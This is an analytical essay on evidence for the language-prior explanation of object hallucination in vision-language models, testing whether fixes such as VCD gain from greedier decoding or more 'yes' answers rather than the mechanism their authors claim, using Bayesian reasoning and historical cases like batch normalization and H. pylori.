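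This kind of confusion is common in machine learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes four bad habits in the field's papers. Two of them are failing to separate explanation from speculation and failing to identify where a gain came from, as when researchers credit a new network design for an improvement that came from tuning the training settings. A decoding paper can easily do both by crediting the wrong part of the method and then explaining why that part worked.

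### The argument at its best

Few scientific arguments are deductively valid, so it would be unfair to reject this one on that ground alone. It is more plausible as what the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1965) called an inference to the best explanation, in which it is reasonable to accept a hypothesis when it explains the evidence better than any available rival. Supporters of the language-prior explanation can point out that models favor typical colors and common objects when noise hides the image, and that several fixes designed to counter this tendency have raised scores on several models. In 2023, it was reasonable to think that these findings had a single cause.

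An inference to the best explanation is weak if plausible alternatives were left out. Greedier sampling and a greater tendency to answer "yes" would also explain higher POPE scores, and neither requires the correction to have changed a language prior. Once researchers had tested these alternatives, the scores were much weaker evidence for the language-prior explanation. The results with noisy images were unaffected because they did not depend on the fix.

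Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, offers a stricter standard in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Agreement between a claim and the data counts for little unless the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Even if the language-prior explanation were false, VCD would probably have scored higher than direct sampling, because the constraint would still have raised its scores. The experiment was therefore a reasonable test of whether VCD as a whole beat direct sampling, but a weak test of whether the language-prior explanation was correct.

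Another way to strengthen the argument is to treat the fix as an experiment on the cause. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. An intervention, in his sense, must change the supposed cause and affect the outcome only through that cause. Leng and colleagues didn't check whether VCD meets the first condition, and VCD could also affect the score by other routes, including the constraint and a shift towards "yes".

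If VCD worked exactly as intended, though, its success would be good evidence. In the simple sum of evidence and prior, e + p, VCD's corrected score is 2e + p if noise removes only the evidence. A hallucination disappears when

e + p > 0 and 2e + p < 0

The second sum is smaller than the first only if e is negative, which means the image counted against the object and the model would not have named it without the prior. Under these assumptions, the prior caused every hallucination that VCD removes. VCD couldn't remove an error of perception, such as the dog that looked like a cat, because doubling positive evidence strengthens the wrong answer.

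The inference fails if noise has some other effect. For the dog, the model gave "cat" a score of +2.0. Suppose the noise produced a shape even more like a cat, and the altered score was +5.0. The corrected score would be 2 × 2.0 − 5.0, or −1.0. The hallucination would vanish even though the prior hadn't caused it. Inferring a cause from a successful correction is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about the altered pass, which researchers can check by looking at that pass's scores.

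### A worked example in probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much a success should change someone's mind. Suppose a researcher gives the language-prior explanation a 50% chance of being right. She thinks a fix based on it has a probability of 0.8 of raising the score if the explanation is right. If it is wrong, she still gives the fix a probability of 0.6, because greedier sampling or extra "yes" answers might raise the score anyway. (All these numbers are invented.) The fix succeeds, and her belief becomes

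(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

A rise from 50% to 57% is real but weak support for the explanation. The strength of the support depends on the ratio between the probability of the result if the explanation is right, which is 0.8, and its probability if the explanation is wrong, not on the 0.8 alone. Here that ratio is only 1.33.

Now suppose she also tests a sham control, a change that shares the fix's side effects but lacks the mechanism that is supposed to make it work. It could keep the plausibility constraint, for example, and replace the correction with random numbers of a similar size. There are now three possible results. The first two rows of this table split the earlier 0.8 and 0.6 according to how the control performs:

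| Result | Probability if the explanation is right | Probability if it is wrong | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises, control does worse | 0.50 | 0.05 | 91% |
| Score rises, control does as well | 0.30 | 0.55 | 35% |
| Score does not rise | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |

If the fix beats the control, her belief in the explanation rises from 50% to 91%, because that result would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong. If the control does as well as the fix, her belief drops to 35%, almost as low as if the score hadn't risen at all. Her belief stays above zero because the prior might still cause hallucinations that this correction fails to remove.

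Many weak successes could add up to a strong case if they were independent. Ten such results, each with a ratio of 1.33, would take her from 50% to about 95%. But the published successes are far from independent. Many of the methods use the same formula, constraint and benchmark, and several papers compare their method with direct sampling. Whatever inflated the first score would probably inflate the others. Researchers are also more likely to publish a fix that works than one that doesn't, so a reader would expect to see successes whether or not the explanation is right.

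### Rival fixes with rival explanations

Other groups have reported gains from fixes based on different theories of the cause. If a better score confirmed the theory behind a fix, it would confirm all of these theories too.

NoLan treats the model's output from the text alone as the language prior. NoLan-Plus varies the strength of its correction from token to token, between 0.8 and 1.6. The correction is strongest when the outputs with and without the image are most alike, because Ren and colleagues had found that they were more alike when the model hallucinated.

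Wang, Aniri and colleagues blame attention instead. They measured LLaVA-1.5's attention on 500 MSCOCO images and found that VCD's noise and ICD's misleading prompts both shifted attention from the image towards the text. Their method, attention-steerable contrastive decoding (ASCD), therefore steers attention directly. Like VCD and ICD, it contrasts two passes. In one, it adjusts the attention heads that most favor text so that the image gets more weight. In the other, it weakens attention to the few visual tokens that normally receive the most.

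ASCD reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained a hallucinated object from 53.2% to 35.6%. On POPE, it raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.5% and F1 from 84.1% to 86.3%. Greedier sampling can't explain these gains, because decoding was greedy both with and without ASCD. The POPE gains are less impressive than they look, because the accuracy and F1 figures together imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 6% to 11% and that discrimination (d′) fell from about 2.3 to 2.2. The caption result is much stronger, but the main results include CHAIR scores without recall, so some of the drop could come from captions that mention fewer objects.

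A third group, which includes several of POPE's designers, places the problem in the output layer. This is the last part of the language model, which converts its internal state into a logit for each token. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, reached this conclusion after examining the model's internal states. Their fix, Obliviate, retrains only this layer, about 2% of the model's parameters. They have the model describe images from its own training data, and they pick out the phrases that mention objects missing from the images. They then train the layer to make those phrases less probable, while continuing to train it on correct text.

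The test of Obliviate used 500 training images and copies of them with a black patch over one object. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly denied the covered object's presence 49.0% of the time before retraining and 84.2% afterward. But its hit rate for objects in the original images fell from 95.4% to about 82%. Most of the change was therefore a greater tendency to say "no", though d′ also rose from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the model got somewhat better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

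One fix is also based on vision. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) starts from the observation that shallow visual features, from the early layers of an image encoder, lead to more hallucinations than deep ones. Its method, LayerCD, contrasts a pass using deep features with one using shallow features. LayerCD beat both regular decoding and VCD on POPE, and its designers took the results as a strong demonstration that shallow features help to filter out hallucinations.

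These explanations overlap. Wang, Aniri and colleagues illustrate ASCD with a photograph of an orange that looks blue. When they reduce attention to the image, the model relies on what it has learned from text and answers that the fruit's color is orange. In that account, weak attention to the image lets the language prior determine the answer, so both are part of the cause. The bias that Li, Zhou and colleagues found in the output layer partly reflects co-occurrence. When a picture contains a remote control, an absent television gets a higher logit than less closely related objects. That association is also learned, and it counts as a language prior under a broad definition.

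A fix can also work without acting on whatever went wrong. In the earlier example of the bench that wasn't there, the evidence was −1.5 and the prior was +2.0. Reducing the prior to +1.4 would stop the model from mentioning the bench, but so would strengthening the evidence to −2.1. Either fix would succeed, whether the prior was unusually strong or the evidence unusually weak. Where a fix acts also doesn't reliably show where the fault is. Glasses correct a fault in the eye by bending light in front of it. Similarly, a retrained output layer could compensate for errors that began much earlier in the network.

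Comparisons within a method are more informative than its overall score. Wang, Aniri and colleagues also steered 32 attention heads chosen at random, and got worse results than with the 32 that most favored text. Suppressing random visual tokens was likewise less effective than suppressing the same number of heavily attended ones. These comparisons show that the choice of heads and tokens matters, so steering as such can't account for the whole effect. They don't show that those heads caused the hallucinations.

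### Two earlier fixes that worked for other reasons

Machine learning researchers have made this argument before. One especially close case also concerned language priors in models that answer questions about images.

In VQA-CP, a dataset researchers were using around 2019, the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that merely memorizes the usual answers does badly on the test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to prevent this by training the model to rely on the image regions that people considered relevant. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points, and the natural explanation was that the models had learned to rely on those regions.

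Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that explanation by giving the methods the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human scores, so that the least relevant parts of the image became the most important. In two others they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn in every round of training. The model without either method scored 40.1%. These are the results with them:

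| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn each round | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The small differences between the rows were not statistically significant. The versions also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 90% or more. Training on the relevant regions made the models somewhat better at using those regions but didn't make their answers more accurate. Even then, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's relied most on a region that people had ranked among the three most relevant.

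Shrestha and colleagues argue that the methods worked by interfering with training. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, which suggests that the models were forgetting the usual answers. Forgetting them helps on a test where they are wrong, but on an ordinary dataset, where they are still useful, accuracy dropped from 64.4% to about 60%. To check their explanation, they replaced the regions with a crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. It raised test accuracy to 48.9% even when they applied it to only 1% of the data.

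In this case, scores rose on the intended test, and the researchers were right that language priors were a problem but wrong about how the fix dealt with them. The same could be true of contrastive decoding. If the correction turns out to do nothing useful, that is evidence against the explanation of how the fix works, but the priors could still be causing hallucinations.

The second case, batch normalization, is much better known. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to train neural networks faster and more reliably. For each small batch of training examples, it rescales the values inside a layer to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Ioffe and Szegedy designed it to reduce "internal covariate shift", in which each layer has to keep adjusting because updates to earlier layers change its inputs. The technique was very successful, and many people believed it worked for that reason.

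Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They added random noise after the normalization, with a mean and variance that changed at every training step, which made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized one. When they added the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network, it failed to train.

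They also checked whether batch normalization reduces the shift at all. The original idea was rather loose, so they had to define a measure. They calculated how a layer's parameters would change in the next training step, then recalculated the change after updating all the earlier layers. The difference shows how much the earlier updates disturb the layer. This difference was often as large with batch normalization as without it, or larger. Santurkar and colleagues propose instead that the technique makes the training problem smoother, so that the program can safely take larger steps. Other kinds of normalization had a similar effect and worked about as well.

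The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the original explanation of batch normalization as apparently invalid, while still recommending the technique. It adds that internal covariate shift deserves no more criticism than thousands of equally vague claims in the field. That is fair to Ioffe and Szegedy, but because their explanation was vague, nobody could test it properly until someone decided what to measure. "Language prior" has the same problem, with at least four meanings in use. The contrastive decoding case is also weaker in one respect, because nobody doubts that batch normalization improves training.

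### A treatment that did help to confirm a cause

Sometimes a successful treatment is good evidence of a cause. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors believed that stomach acid caused ulcers, and the effects of drugs seemed to support this. Cimetidine, which reduces acid, healed many ulcers, but they often came back when patients stopped taking it.

In 1984, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported finding a curved bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost all their patients with ulcers of the stomach or duodenum (the first part of the intestine). This correlation did not show that the bacteria caused ulcers, since they might have thrived in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed inflammation of the stomach, though not an ulcer.

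The treatment trials made the case much stronger. *Effect of Ranitidine and Amoxicillin plus Metronidazole on the Eradication of Helicobacter pylori and the Recurrence of Duodenal Ulcer* (Hentschel et al., 1993) reports a trial of 104 infected patients. All of them took the same acid-reducing drug, and they were randomly assigned to also take either two antibiotics or identical-looking placebos for 12 days. The antibiotics eliminated the bacteria in 89% of patients, compared with 2% in the placebo group. Over the following year, ulcers returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group.

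This trial differed from the VCD experiments in three ways. The researchers checked for the supposed cause directly, in tissue samples taken before and after treatment, so they knew whether the antibiotics had removed it. Both groups took the acid drug and the same number of pills, so neither the drug nor the number of pills could explain the difference between the groups. Recurrence also tracked infection in individual patients, with ulcers returning in only 1 of the 46 who had lost the infection and in 45 of the 53 who still had it.

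The antibiotics might still have prevented ulcers in some way unrelated to this bacterium. An earlier trial by Marshall and colleagues (1988), *Prospective Double-Blind Trial of Duodenal Ulcer Relapse after Eradication of Campylobacter pylori*, made that less likely because it found the same pattern with different drugs. Ulcers came back in 21% of patients whose bacteria were gone and 84% of those whose bacteria had survived. An unrelated effect would have had to occur with both sets of drugs, and mainly in the patients who had lost their infection.

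Even so, the trials didn't show that *H. pylori* causes every ulcer. Painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the others, and most infected people never develop an ulcer. Acid also matters, which is why the older acid-reducing drugs helped ulcers heal, but doctors could learn little from that success about why the ulcers kept coming back.

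## How much of the gain comes from decoding more greedily

The ulcer trial kept the acid-reducing drug the same in both groups, but Leng and colleagues' main comparison changed both the contrastive correction and the plausibility constraint. Researchers can test whether the correction produced the gain by keeping the constraint and dropping the correction, or by using greedy decoding both with and without VCD. Yin and colleagues ran both tests in a paper presented at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2025. In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues extended the tests to detailed captions and newer models.

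### How the constraint changes sampling

In the cell phone example, the model gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%. At the default threshold, the constraint removes any answer below 9.12%, including "yes", so the model answers "no" every time, with or without a contrastive correction.

When the model is less than about 91% sure, the constraint keeps both answers and so has no effect. A model that is 70% sure will still sample the other answer 30% of the time. The constraint alone therefore makes decoding only partly greedy.

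The correction can make decoding even greedier. If the altered pass gives "yes" and "no" equal scores, the correction doubles the gap between their logits, as in the NoLan comparison. This would raise a 70% probability of "no" to 84%. Halving the temperature, a setting that divides every logit before the softmax, would have exactly the same effect. Testing the constraint alone can therefore understate how much of VCD's gain comes from greedier decoding.

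Using greedy decoding both with and without VCD avoids this problem. Doubling every gap between token scores never changes which token ranks first, and the constraint never removes the top token. So if VCD changes a greedy answer, the correction must have changed which token ranks first.

Leng and colleagues acknowledged that when the model is confident, the constraint trims the candidate tokens, "often retaining a singular token with high probability". But they presented this as protection against VCD's side effects, not as a source of its gains.

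### The constraint without the correction

Yin and colleagues first tested the constraint alone on POPE's GQA questions. They chose GQA because the models' answers there were already fairly balanced between "yes" and "no", so a method would gain little just by adding yes answers. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
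| Sampling with the constraint alone | 85.4% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| Sampling with VCD | 86.6% | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Greedy decoding, no fix | 89.4% | 84.0% | 80.9% |

In the popular and adversarial settings, the constraint accounts for all but 0.1 points of VCD's gain. In the random setting, it accounts for 1.6 of the 2.8 points. The other 1.2 points may come from a greater tendency to answer "yes", since VCD raised the yes rate from 45.6% to 52.5% and the constraint alone left it almost unchanged.

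Yin and colleagues somewhat overstate their own result. They put the constraint's contribution at about 2.5%, but the gains in their GQA results range from 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models. The results also vary by dataset. Averaging their figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B over the three settings gives:

| | GQA | A-OKVQA | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 78.7% | 79.9% | 82.1% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 80.1% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
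| Sampling with VCD | 80.6% | 80.7% | 84.9% |
| Greedy decoding, no fix | 84.8% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Greedy decoding with VCD | 82.8% | 81.6% | 85.6% |

Over all three datasets, VCD gained 1.8 points and the constraint alone gained 1.6, so the constraint accounts for most of the average gain. But adding the correction to the constraint raised accuracy by about a point on MSCOCO and lowered it by about a point on A-OKVQA, opposite effects that the average hides.

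Switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised accuracy by 3.4 to 6.0 points, more than VCD did on any of the datasets, and it doesn't require a second run of the model. Adding VCD to greedy decoding lowered accuracy on GQA and A-OKVQA and made almost no difference on MSCOCO.

Even on MSCOCO, VCD changed the scores for individual settings. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on random questions and fell from 83.6% to 81.9% on adversarial ones. Greedier decoding can't explain the rise, because both runs were greedy. The fall is hard to reconcile with VCD's intended mechanism, because adversarial questions name absent objects that fit the scene, which is where learned associations should mislead the model most. On all three datasets, VCD compared least favorably with plain greedy decoding in the adversarial setting.

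### Other benchmarks and captions

Besides POPE, Yin and colleagues tested VCD on the perception part of MME, which has a maximum score of 2,000. Adding VCD to sampling raised the score by about 80 points, from 1282.1 to 1361.7, but the constraint alone scored higher, at 1392.4. Adding VCD to greedy decoding lowered the score by about 85 points, from 1475.1 to 1389.9.

VCD also made captions worse with greedy decoding. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID. With sampling, VCD raised the share from 23.2% to 25.8%, while the constraint alone lowered it to 22.4%.

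Bendre and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 500 MSCOCO images, with LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer models. The figures are the percentages of captions with at least one hallucinated object:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
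| Greedy decoding, no fix | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD already includes the constraint, so it would match the constraint alone if its correction had no effect. Instead, it was 3.8 to 5.3 points worse on every model. The correction seems to have cancelled most or all of the constraint's benefit. Comparing VCD only with the usual baseline can therefore be misleading. On Qwen2.5-VL, VCD appears to reduce hallucination from 31.2% to 28.8%, but the constraint alone reduces it to 23.5%. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, which removes more tokens, improved VCD's score on all three models.

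Bendre and colleagues don't report recall with CHAIR, but they do report LLaVA-Bench scores for open-ended answers. Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on all three models, including 62.1 to 56.1 on LLaVA-1.5 and 83.6 to 73.9 on Qwen2.5-VL. This makes it less likely that greedy decoding simply produces less informative text, though LLaVA-Bench uses different questions from the CHAIR test.

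### The exception for SID

On LLaVA-1.5, 51.8% of captions contained hallucinations with SID, compared with 53.4% with the constraint alone. SID's object-level score was also lower, at 15.0% compared with 16.3%. The difference in captions is eight out of 500, so it could be chance, and greedy decoding without SID did better than both. On the two newer models, SID was clearly worse than the constraint alone.

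*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for SID, from a comparison of several methods on LLaVA-1.5 using greedy decoding. SID reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 50.9% to 48.0% and raised accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions from 79.1% to 81.8%. VCD raised the share of captions with a hallucination to 54.6% and lowered adversarial accuracy to 78.4%. Two groups now agree that VCD makes a greedy model's captions worse, but they disagree about SID. SID's correction may help LLaVA-1.5 in some way that greedier decoding can't explain.

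### Why the caption scores are so far apart

With greedy decoding and no fix, Yin and colleagues found hallucinations in 21.6% of captions. Bendre and colleagues found them in 50.0% of LLaVA-1.5's captions, and Yu and colleagues in 50.9%. The difference is most likely due to caption length. Bendre and colleagues asked for a detailed description and allowed up to 1,024 tokens, and Yu and colleagues allowed 512. Yin and colleagues don't give their prompt or their limit, but a rate near 20% would fit much shorter captions. Li and colleagues showed in a test with two prompts that even a modest difference in length can have a large effect.

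Comparing VCD's 25.4% in one paper with a 50.0% baseline in another therefore doesn't show that VCD halves hallucination. The comparisons within each paper are still useful, and in each one VCD gives worse captions than plain greedy decoding.

### Are constrained captions really greedy?

On a yes/no question, the constraint often reproduces greedy decoding exactly. In a long answer, the model makes hundreds of choices, and several tokens may pass the threshold each time. Bendre and colleagues measured how similar the results were by comparing the words in different answers to the 60 LLaVA-Bench questions. For two answers with sets of word pieces A and B, the overlap is

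J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"A red bus" and "a red car" share two words out of four different ones, so their overlap is 0.5. These are the average overlaps for LLaVA-1.5, where a threshold of 0 means no constraint:

| Threshold | Overlap with greedy answers | Overlap with sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.339 | 0.279 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.314 |
| 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.583 | 0.342 |
| 1.0 | 0.968 | 0.351 |

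As the threshold rises, the answers become much more like greedy ones and only slightly more like sampled ones. The pattern was similar for the other two models. It also held for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL when Bendre and colleagues compared pairs of adjacent tokens to account for word order, or left out common words such as "the". At a threshold of 1.0, only the top token should survive, so the overlap with greedy answers should be exactly 1. It was slightly lower, which Bendre and colleagues attribute to near-ties between tokens, since one different choice early on can change everything after it.

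The evidence is weaker at 0.1, the threshold VCD uses. Bendre and colleagues point out that answers at this threshold are already closer to greedy answers than to sampled ones, but the same was true of answers with no constraint (0.339 compared with 0.279). This isn't surprising, because greedy answers consist of the model's most typical choices, so a sampled answer has more in common with them than with another sampled answer. At 0.1, similarity to greedy answers rises modestly from 0.339 to 0.405, and the confidence intervals overlap.

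Yet at the same threshold, the constraint achieved over 90% of greedy decoding's reduction in hallucinated captions on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and 54% on LLaVA-1.5. This is probably because the constraint mainly removes improbable tokens and leaves the rest of the wording fairly free. One improbable object name is enough to make a caption count as hallucinated. For captions, the constraint's effect is therefore better described as "less random" than as "greedy". Under either description, the benefit doesn't depend on a second pass.

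### Turning the constraint on and off

*CONCOR*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, kept the correction and switched only the constraint on and off. It tested VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using sampling throughout. With all four methods, the constraint raised F1 on POPE's 9,000 MSCOCO questions and reduced hallucination in image descriptions from AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. The altered passes were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the improvement.

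This experiment complements the tests of the constraint alone, but it is harder to interpret. Without the constraint, a contrastive correction can promote absurd tokens, like the giraffe in the earlier example. Turning the constraint on may therefore have helped both by making sampling less random and by blocking mistakes that the correction had introduced. The comparison doesn't separate these effects, and it has no greedy baseline. It does show that we can learn little about the correction from a score for VCD or SID as a whole.

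The AMBER runs also used two common filters that discard improbable tokens. One keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, and the other keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The constraint improved the results even with these filters, so a baseline with ordinary filtered sampling isn't necessarily a fair substitute for one with the constraint.

### Methods that beat greedy decoding

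Greedy decoding doesn't change the logits at any step, so it can't correct a model that ranks the wrong word first. It prevents errors in which sampling picks a hallucinated object even though the model gave another token a higher probability. About half of LLaVA-1.5's detailed captions still contain a hallucination under greedy decoding, and in those captions the hallucinated word was the model's top-ranked token. These are the most important errors for the language-prior explanation to account for, but a comparison with sampling mixes them with errors caused by random draws.

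Some recent methods do reduce hallucination under greedy decoding, including ASCD, an attention-steering method from Wang, Aniri and colleagues, and Fox, from Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues argue that certain attention heads fail to focus on the image and rely on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, which allows language priors to influence the output. Fox finds heads that both attend strongly to the system prompt and spread their attention thinly across the image, and it runs the model a second time with those heads disrupted.

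Unlike VCD, Fox adds the second pass to the first instead of subtracting it:

z_final = z_1 + λ · z_2

When the two passes largely agree, λ is 2. If they agreed exactly, every final logit would be three times the original, which is the same as sampling at a third of the temperature. So Fox, like VCD, could beat ordinary sampling without correcting anything. Yu and colleagues' main results use sampling, but they repeated the LLaVA-1.5 tests with greedy decoding to rule out effects of randomness:

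| LLaVA-1.5 | Without Fox | With Fox | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, sampling | 81.5% | 86.0% | 4.5 points |
| POPE accuracy, greedy | 84.8% | 86.3% | 1.5 points |
| Captions with a hallucination, sampling | 57.6% | 46.4% | 11.2 points |
| Captions with a hallucination, greedy | 50.9% | 42.6% | 8.3 points |

Greedy decoding removes about two-thirds of Fox's average advantage across the three POPE settings, but only about a quarter of its advantage on captions. The remaining POPE gain comes mostly from the adversarial questions, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 82.4%, compared with a rise of 0.1 points on the random ones. This pattern would be expected from a fix for misleading associations, and it is the opposite of VCD's. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the false-alarm rate on adversarial questions fell from about 31% to 19%. The hit rate also fell, from about 89%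 to 84%, so part of the change was a greater tendency to say "no".

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger improvement in captions. Its method, DMAS, changes the model's internal activations while the model is running. The researchers first record how each attention head's output differs between correct and incorrect answers, and between clear and noisy images. They then add these differences to the heads where they are largest. DMAS has four versions of the adjustment based on correct and incorrect answers, and chooses among them according to the topic of the question.

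They ran their experiments at temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination fell from 51.0% to 30.8%. The 51.0% baseline is close to the greedy results from Bendre and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues, so the comparison appears fair.

The POPE comparison is less convincing. DMAS raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 81.4% to 86.8% on MSCOCO and from 78.3% to 85.3% on GQA. Yin, Si and Wang reported averages close to those baselines with sampling (82.1% and 78.7%) and much higher ones with greedy decoding (85.5% and 84.8%). The 81.4% baseline on MSCOCO also matches the average of the direct-sampling scores that Ren and colleagues used for NoLan. If the DMAS baselines came from sampling, its gains over greedy decoding would be roughly 1.3 points on MSCOCO and 0.5 on GQA, not 5.4 and 7.0. These are only estimates, because they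 compare runs from different papers.

The caption results for ASCD, Fox and DMAS are good evidence that some fixes do more than reduce randomness. They don't rule out other ways to improve a score, such as mentioning fewer objects, and the main CHAIR results for DMAS don't include recall. Yu and colleagues have some evidence that Fox's gain doesn't come from mentioning fewer objects. They had GPT-4V grade LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 50 images, and the average grade for detail rose from 5.82 to 6.19 out of 10 with Fox.

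Beating greedy decoding also doesn't show which theory of the cause is correct. Fox attributes hallucinations to heads that rely on language priors, while ASCD attributes them to the balance of attention between image and text. The largest part of DMAS's improvement comes from an adjustment based on the difference between right and wrong answers. That difference could reflect a language prior, poor perception or both. With that adjustment alone, 34.2% of captions contained a hallucination, compared with 42.4% for the adjustment based on clear and noisy images.

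## Gains from a change in how readily the model says yes or names objects

In greedy-decoding runs by Yin and colleagues, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the random MSCOCO questions from 87.1% to 88.6%. Greedier decoding can't explain this gain because the baseline was already greedy. The model hallucinated more with VCD, but its accuracy rose because it missed fewer real objects. The gain therefore doesn't support the language-prior explanation.

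In the greedy run by Bendre and colleagues, misses made up 80% of this model's errors. Removing every hallucination and changing nothing else would raise accuracy by only 2.9 points, while finding every missed object would raise it by 11.6. A fix that makes the model say yes more readily can therefore raise accuracy without removing any hallucinations, as long as more than half of the "no" answers it changes to "yes" were misses.

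### More yes answers, more hallucinations

Yin and colleagues report accuracy and the yes rate, and the two kinds of error follow from those because half of POPE's questions have the answer yes. In percentages,

hit rate = yes rate + accuracy − 50

false-alarm rate = yes rate − accuracy + 50

On the random MSCOCO questions, VCD raised the yes rate from 39.2% to 46.4%. The hit rate rose from 76.3% to 85.0%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8%. This setting has 1,500 questions about objects that are in the image and 1,500 about objects that are not. The model therefore correctly said yes to about 130 more present objects and wrongly said yes to about 85 more absent ones. The net increase of 45 correct answers accounts for the entire 1.5-point gain in accuracy.

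The same shift lowered accuracy where the model already leaned towards yes. On GQA's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes 54.0% of the time with plain greedy decoding and 63.3% with VCD, and its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. It found more of the real objects (91.3%, up from 84.9%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 23.1% to 35.3%. VCD pushed the answers towards yes on both sets of questions, and whether the score rose or fell depended on how many real objects the model had been missing.

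Bendre and colleagues' figures for all 9,000 MSCOCO questions show that F1, POPE's main score, can rise when a model says yes more readily, even if it also hallucinates more. With greedy decoding, VCD cut misses from 1,047 to about 750 but raised hallucinations from 257 to about 590. F1 rose from 84.1% to 84.8%, while accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.0%.

Reporting the bias doesn't fully solve the problem. *HallusionBench* (2023), another test of vision-language models, introduced two measures of a model's tendency to say yes or no. One is the gap between how often the model says yes and how often yes is correct, which should be close to zero. The other is the share of wrong answers that are a mistaken "yes", which should be close to 50%. In Bendre and colleagues' run, VCD moved the first from −8.8 points to −1.8 and the second from 20% to 44%. VCD made the model less biased, but the bias had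 been towards "no", and reducing it led to more hallucinations.

### What the noisy image does to the answers

VCD's altered pass is meant to bring out hallucinations so that subtraction can remove them. Yin and colleagues checked this using the answers LLaVA-1.5 gave from the noisy image alone. On the random MSCOCO questions, the model said yes 28.2% of the time and was correct 76.7% of the time. This implies a hit rate of 54.9% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, so the noise made the model miss far more real objects and hallucinate slightly less. On the adversarial GQA questions, the noise lowered the false-alarm rate from 23.1% to 19.8%.

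They report that SID's altered pass also leans towards "no", but their MSCOCO figures for it are inconsistent. They list a yes rate of 23.6% and an accuracy of 79.0%, yet a model that says yes to only 23.6% of the questions on a balanced test can score at most 73.6%.

Subtracting a pass that leans towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes". Suppose the logit difference z_yes − z_no is −0.5 with the clean image and −2.0 with the noisy one. At VCD's default strength, the corrected difference is 2 × (−0.5) − (−2.0), or +1.0, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes" whether or not the object is in the picture.

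Yin and colleagues think that noise hides parts of the image, so the model fails to detect the object and says no. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked how many pieces of fruit in a picture were uncut. It wrongly answered four for the clean image, then three, two and none as the noise increased. With VCD, the answer was still four. They conclude that hallucinations often arise because a model fails to connect a word such as "uncut" with what the image shows, and that the explanation behind VCD, language priors, is wrong. One counting question can't establish that. The yes rates are better evidence, but they count against VCD's design more than against the theory behind it. Leng and colleagues had found that noise made models hallucinate frequent objects more often. That may still be true of particular objects, but across these yes-or-no questions the noisy image produced fewer hallucinations.

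If a habit of answering "no" counts as a language prior, VCD may well be weakening a prior. But this prior was reducing hallucinations, so weakening it can't show that priors cause them.

### Two changes that only favor yes

If extra yes answers are enough to produce VCD's gains, then a change that does nothing but add yes answers should produce them too. Yin and colleagues built two such sham controls. One is the "Answer Yes if possible" prompt. The other leaves the question alone and changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model's probabilities for the two answers are close:

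|p(yes) − p(no)| < τ

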